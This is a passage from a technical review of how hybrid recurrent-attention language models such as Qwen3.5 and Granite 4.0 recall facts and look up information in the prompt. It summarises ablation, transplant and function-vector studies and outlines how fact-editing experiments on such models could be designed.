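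By the end of the prompt, the learned state's direct influence on Qwen's output had fallen to 0.03% on Young's measure. Yet for 23 of the 27 newly solved problems, the new solution differed from the original attempt at the first character. A small early influence may be enough to start a better solution when the model can already write one. This success with programming may not carry over to facts, because replacing "France" with "England" after "Emmanuel Macron is the President of" would require overriding a strong prediction of one particular word.

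Both studies trained the model for a whole task. A starting state for one fact would also have to leave facts about other subjects unchanged. In principle, if $S_0$ holds a single value stored under a key that matches "Macron", the layer returns much of that value only when its query resembles the key, much as a ROME edit responds to one subject. A state offset would work the same way without fading. Either could be tested by fitting it to CounterFact records and measuring efficacy, generalisation and specificity at several prompt lengths.

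A fact in the prompt can also become a lasting edit to the weights. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) trained a model without the fact in its prompt to imitate the same model with it. In that early experiment, the trained model kept most of the fact's effect and performed about as well as ROME. The method does not require knowing where the fact is stored, so in principle it could be applied to Mamba without choosing which of $W_a$, $W_g$ and $W_o$ to edit.

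## What changes in models that mix recurrent layers with attention?

Most newer models with recurrent layers are hybrids, which have attention in a minority of their layers and usually MLPs as well. Such a model could store a fact in its recurrent, attention or MLP weights, and that information could reach the end of the prompt through the recurrent state or through attention. Researchers have worked out in some detail how hybrids look up information in the prompt, but have hardly begun to study where they store facts.

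### Why recent models mix the two

The main reason to mix recurrent layers with attention is to save memory. For models of 1.5 billion parameters reading 128K tokens, *When to Think Fast and Slow?* (2026) reports a cache of 25.77 GB for a transformer and 3.22 GB for hybrids with three attention layers. A hybrid's recurrent state adds only about 20 MB, whatever the prompt length. The few attention layers also restore much of the recall from long prompts that purely recurrent models lack.

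The developers of Qwen3.5 put one attention layer after every three Gated DeltaNet layers. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), equal numbers of the two would waste cache, and seven recurrent layers per attention layer would lose recall. Granite 4.0 and Nemotron-H use even less attention:

| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24 (Gated DeltaNet) | 8 | one in each of the 32 layers |
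| Granite 4.0, 1B and 7B | 36 (Mamba-2) | 4 | one in each of the 40 layers |
| Nemotron-H, 52 layers | 24 (Mamba-2) | 4 | 24 separate layers |

All three include MLPs, which Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 lack. In their 2025 comparison of 17 models, Lee and colleagues found that hybrids improved when both the Mamba and the attention layers had MLPs, and got worse when only one kind did. They suggest that part of a Mamba layer already works like an MLP, so a separate one may be partly redundant. If so, both that part and the separate MLP could help recall facts in a hybrid.

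### Heads that gather and aggregate

A model answers a question on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, by outputting a letter, so it must find the right option's letter in the prompt as well as know the answer. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, traced this lookup to two kinds of head. A gather head condenses each option into the vector at the option's last token. At the end of the prompt, an aggregate head in a later layer reads these summaries and selects one.

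The researchers cut the upper layers off Llama-3.1-8B and kept one head of each kind in the last two remaining layers. The shortened model still scored 66% on MMLU, but only 39% on six benchmarks of science and common-sense knowledge that don't require a letter as the answer. Removing either head lowered the MMLU score to about 25%, the level of guessing, but left the knowledge score at 39%.

Two purely recurrent models used the same two steps, but with weaker heads. The shortened Llama reached 98% of its MMLU score with one aggregate head, whereas Falcon-Mamba needed four channels to reach 86%. Bick and colleagues attribute this to hidden attention that spreads over neighbouring tokens instead of focusing on one. In the hybrid Zamba2-7B, aggregation happened in the attention layers. Disabling it in nine attention heads cut MMLU from 64.3% to 34.9%, while the knowledge score stayed near 70%.

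MMLU is therefore a poor measure of stored facts. When a model's score falls after many edits, the edits may have damaged its lookup rather than its knowledge. In the reproduction of AlphaEdit, for example, LLaMA3-8B ended well below chance, which a loss of knowledge alone would not explain.

### Eight pairs and one question

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, studied what the recurrent layers contribute to such a lookup. Each prompt lists eight key-value pairs, such as "mango=wood" and "cherry=steel", followed by a query for the value of one key, and ends just before the answer. They used 100 prompts in each of three formats. In the main format, the intact Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 models gave the right value at least 99% of the time.

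Qwen3.5-9B has eight groups of three recurrent layers, with an attention layer after each group. Zeng and colleagues call each group a block. They first cut the model off after each layer in turn, and found that it could not pick the right value until they included attention layer 19, which they call the reader.

They then intervened on the blocks in two ways. For removal, they set the output of a block's recurrent layers to zero at every token and left the MLPs in place. For a transplant, they used two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions. They copied a block's recurrent output at the last token from one prompt, the donor, into the other, the host, and checked whether the model then answered the donor's question.

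| Qwen3.5-9B | Accuracy after removal | Reader's attention on the right pair after removal | Transplants that give the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 1.00 | 0.83 | – |
| First block ("Encode") | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Block just before the reader ("Address") | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.99 |

The Encode block preserves the identity of each token. Replacing it with a linear map that processes each token separately did not reduce accuracy on this task, but it raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text from 10.6 to 44.7.

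The Address block affects the reader mainly through the reader's query. When the researchers recomputed the query at the last token without the block's contribution, the reader's preference for the right pair (measured in log attention) dropped from 5.45 to 1.36. When they instead recomputed the reader's keys for the dictionary entries without the block's contribution, the preference was still 4.80.

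Zeng and colleagues also transplanted the block's recurrent state. They ran both prompts up to the second-last token, copied the state of the three Address layers from donor to host, and let the host process its own last token. The answer changed to the donor's in 99% of cases. Copying the block's input at the last token had no effect, so the information about the question must already have been in the state. In a factual prompt, the equivalent state would carry the subject to the end of the prompt, but in this experiment the object comes from the attention cache, not from the weights.

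### Enough to steer an answer, but not needed for it

It seems odd that the Address block can redirect nearly every answer when the model does just as well without it. The explanation is that later blocks also carry a weaker signal about the question, and two later attention layers can use it. A simple example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that the Address block contributes 10 units of evidence for the key it was asked about, and the later blocks together contribute 2:

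| Run | Evidence for the host's key | Evidence for the donor's key | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 12 | 0 | host's |
| Address block removed | 2 | 0 | host's |
| Address block transplanted | 2 | 10 | donor's |

The transplant determines the answer because it is stronger than the remaining evidence, while removal leaves enough evidence for the right answer. Accuracy measures only which answer ranks first, so it doesn't show that removal weakens the right answer. Removing the Address block reduced the right value's lead over a rival from 23.8 to 11.6 logits.

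Even in this model, removal lowered accuracy to 0.76 when the dictionary stated each value before its key. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has less redundancy, removing the Address block left accuracy at 0.13 in the main format.

The same caution applies to facts. If removing a component leaves an answer unchanged, something else may have taken over.

### Moving the Address block between models

Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 use different recurrent layers, and their developers trained them independently. Zeng and colleagues nevertheless replaced Granite's Address block with Qwen's without changing either model's weights, using fitted linear maps to translate between the two models' vectors.

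| Donor → receiver | Receiver's block removed | Donor's block, recurrent output zeroed | Donor's whole block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B → Granite 1B | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| Granite 1B → Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B → Granite 7B | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| Granite 7B → Qwen3.5-9B | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

The low scores with zeroed recurrent output show that the linear maps and the donor's MLPs could not do the task by themselves. The last transfer was tested with the receiver cut off after its reader, so that later layers could not compensate, and it mostly failed. The intact Qwen model scored 0.75 under that condition. Granite 7B spreads the computation over two blocks with an attention layer between them, which may be why the computation fits poorly into one place in Qwen.

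In larger Qwen models, no single block controls the answer:

| Model | Address blocks | Accuracy after removing them | Successful transplants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

These figures appear to be averages over the three formats. In the two largest models, each Address block guides its own attention layers, so the researchers had to transplant several blocks together. The 35B model, a mixture of experts, depends heavily on its Address blocks, while the 27B model works without them, so redundancy does not simply grow with size. A search for one decisive layer could therefore succeed in a small hybrid and fail in a larger one of the same family.

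### What else the recurrent state holds

Recurrent and attention layers have similarly separate roles in answering questions that take two steps. In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) gave models stories such as one where a ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, then asked where the ball is. The model has to work out "Alice" first, then use it to find "garden". In the hybrids with separate recurrent and attention layers, recurrent layers carried "Alice" forward and mostly attention layers turned it into "garden". In Nemotron-H, the four attention layers accounted for 95% of this second step on one version of the task.

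A few recurrent layers come after the last attention layer, and Kale and colleagues tested whether these could look up a place on their own. They replaced the state in these layers with one from a story in which Alice and Bob had exchanged places. In four of seven hybrids, this multiplied the odds of Alice's new place by 1.3 to 2.7, but usually did not make it the top answer. One of the four, Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, was derived from a larger 12B model that showed no such effect, so architecture alone does not determine whether the effect appears.

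Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, found no exact recall through the recurrent state. They processed a text with Qwen3.5-4B or Falcon-H1-3B, kept only the attention cache or only the recurrent state, and then asked a question. With only the cache, the models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy at finding items. With only the state, they found none, but they still followed an instruction to answer in a particular language 70% to 80% as often as they did with both. With only the cache, they almost never followed this instruction, although they could name the requested language when asked.

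Deleting one memory puts the model in an unnatural condition, so Afendulev and colleagues also combined the cache from one text with the state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the model answered with the value from the first text in the language requested by the second.

These results conflict less than they appear to. Zeng and colleagues copied the state after the model had read the question, so it could hold the key to look up. Afendulev and colleagues kept the state from before the question, so it had to supply the value. The effect that Kale and colleagues found was usually too weak to change the top answer, so a test that counts only correct answers would miss it. The models and tasks also differed.

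Training also affects the balance between attention and the recurrent state. In Lee, Singh and colleagues' *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B answered 30.2% of questions about long texts correctly. Accuracy fell to 20.2% when only attention could carry information from the text to the question, and to 5.1% when only the recurrent state could. Fine-tuning with an extra objective that blocked attention to the text raised accuracy by 3.9 points over ordinary fine-tuning. As in purely recurrent models, poor recall through the state is partly due to how the model has learned to use it.

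### Lookup is separate from stored knowledge

All of these tasks put the answer in the prompt. Zeng and colleagues compared this kind of lookup with stored knowledge by cutting off the upper layers of Qwen3.5-9B. They rescaled each score so that guessing counts as 0 and the full model as 1:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{\text{accuracy of the full model} - \text{chance}}$$

With 24 of the 32 layers, the model kept 94% of its lookup score but only 47% of its score on the six knowledge benchmarks that Bick and colleagues used. Lookup appeared suddenly at the reader, while the knowledge score rose gradually with depth.

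The upper layers thus matter much more for the knowledge benchmarks than for lookup. This doesn't show that the knowledge is stored there, because those layers may be needed to turn what lower layers recalled into a prediction. Each cut removed MLPs together with recurrent or attention layers, so the cuts don't separate the effects of the three. The benchmarks also test common sense and reasoning as well as single facts.

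Removing one kind of layer throughout the model has similar problems. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, did this in Qwen3.5-0.8B. Perplexity rose from 7.6 to 268,337 without the 18 recurrent layers and to 625 without the 6 attention layers. However, removing a layer also removed its MLP, and removing 18 random layers did even more damage.

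Falcon-H1-0.5B allows a cleaner test because it runs Mamba-2 and attention side by side in every layer. Borobia and colleagues disabled each in turn while keeping the MLPs. Perplexity rose from 5.6 to 295 without Mamba-2 and to 17.7 without attention, but MMLU accuracy fell to about chance in both cases. Ordinary prediction in this model therefore depends more on Mamba-2 than on attention. The MLPs may still have held many facts that the damaged model could no longer retrieve or express.

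### Function vectors and the relation in a fact

If a prompt gives several examples of countries and their capitals, a model will usually continue the pattern for a new country. Part of what the model infers from the examples can be a function vector, an activation that makes the model perform the task even without them. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) looked for such vectors in transformers, Mamba, Mamba-2 and two hybrids, Hymba and Zamba2, all with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

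They averaged each head's output at the last token over prompts with ten correct examples of a task. They then inserted this average into prompts whose examples were shuffled, and ranked the heads by how much this boosted the right answer. To test the highest-ranked heads, they added their averages to prompts without examples. In a separate experiment, they replaced these heads' outputs with an average over many tasks.

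In both hybrids, the most effective heads were mainly in the attention layers. Adding function vectors to those layers considerably improved answers on tasks that rely on knowledge stored in the model's parameters, such as naming a country's capital, while adding them to the Mamba layers helped only slightly. The effects were smaller and less consistent on tasks that required understanding a passage, such as judging its sentiment.

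Adding function vectors to Mamba-2 had little effect, although disabling its highest-ranked heads did affect performance. Wang and colleagues suspect that Mamba-2 represents tasks differently, perhaps because each of its heads is small. In Hymba, the comparison between attention and Mamba is uneven because each layer has 25 attention heads but only one Mamba head. Adding vectors to both parts worked better than adding them to attention alone, so the Mamba part contributes.

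These results concern the relation $r$ more than the fact itself. A function vector for "capital of" is the same for France and Japan, so it cannot contain "Paris" or "Tokyo". Some of the parametric tasks, such as capitalising a word, also require no factual knowledge. The study therefore suggests that attention layers in hybrids help specify which kind of fact to retrieve, but it does not show which weights supply the object.

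### What a test of factual editing would have to compare

A non-exhaustive literature search in December 2026 found no studies that used causal tracing to locate stored facts in models that mix recurrent and attention layers, and none that edited single facts in the weights of such models.

Qwen3.5-9B would be a suitable model. Its 32 MLPs, 24 recurrent layers and 8 attention layers each have an output matrix that adds to the residual stream, so ROME could in principle edit any of 64 matrices at the subject's last token. A fair comparison would use the same facts, the same text sample for estimating the covariance, and the same target for each edit. Within a layer, the MLP processes the output of the recurrent or attention part, so the target should be the residual stream after the whole layer.

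Researchers should also control for depth, because only every fourth layer has attention. They should compare an edit to attention in layer 19 with edits to the recurrent part of layer 18 and to the MLPs of both layers. Besides efficacy, generalisation and specificity, they should test whether the model writes the new object in free text and whether it can still look up a value among eight key-value pairs. Without the lookup test, they could mistake damage to the model's lookup ability for a loss of knowledge.

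Editing would show where a change works best, but causal tracing would be needed to show which components supply the original answer. The usual window of ten layers would contain ten MLPs, seven or eight recurrent layers and only two or three attention layers, so MLPs could look more important just because the experiment restored more of them. Restoring equal numbers of each component type would avoid this. Dividing each effect by the probability lost, as Park and Jo did for diffusion models, would make results from different hybrids comparable. In hybrids with experts, such as Granite 7B, the test should also compare each expert with the others active in its layer, as Lu and colleagues did in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

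A researcher could test which path the fact takes to the end of the prompt by adapting the masks in *Balancing Memory Pathways*. Those masks separate a text from a question, but the boundary could instead go directly after "Michael Jordan". The model would then have to complete "plays the sport of" with information about Jordan arriving only through attention or only through the recurrent state. The researcher would also have to block the short convolutions at the boundary, since they could carry part of the name across.
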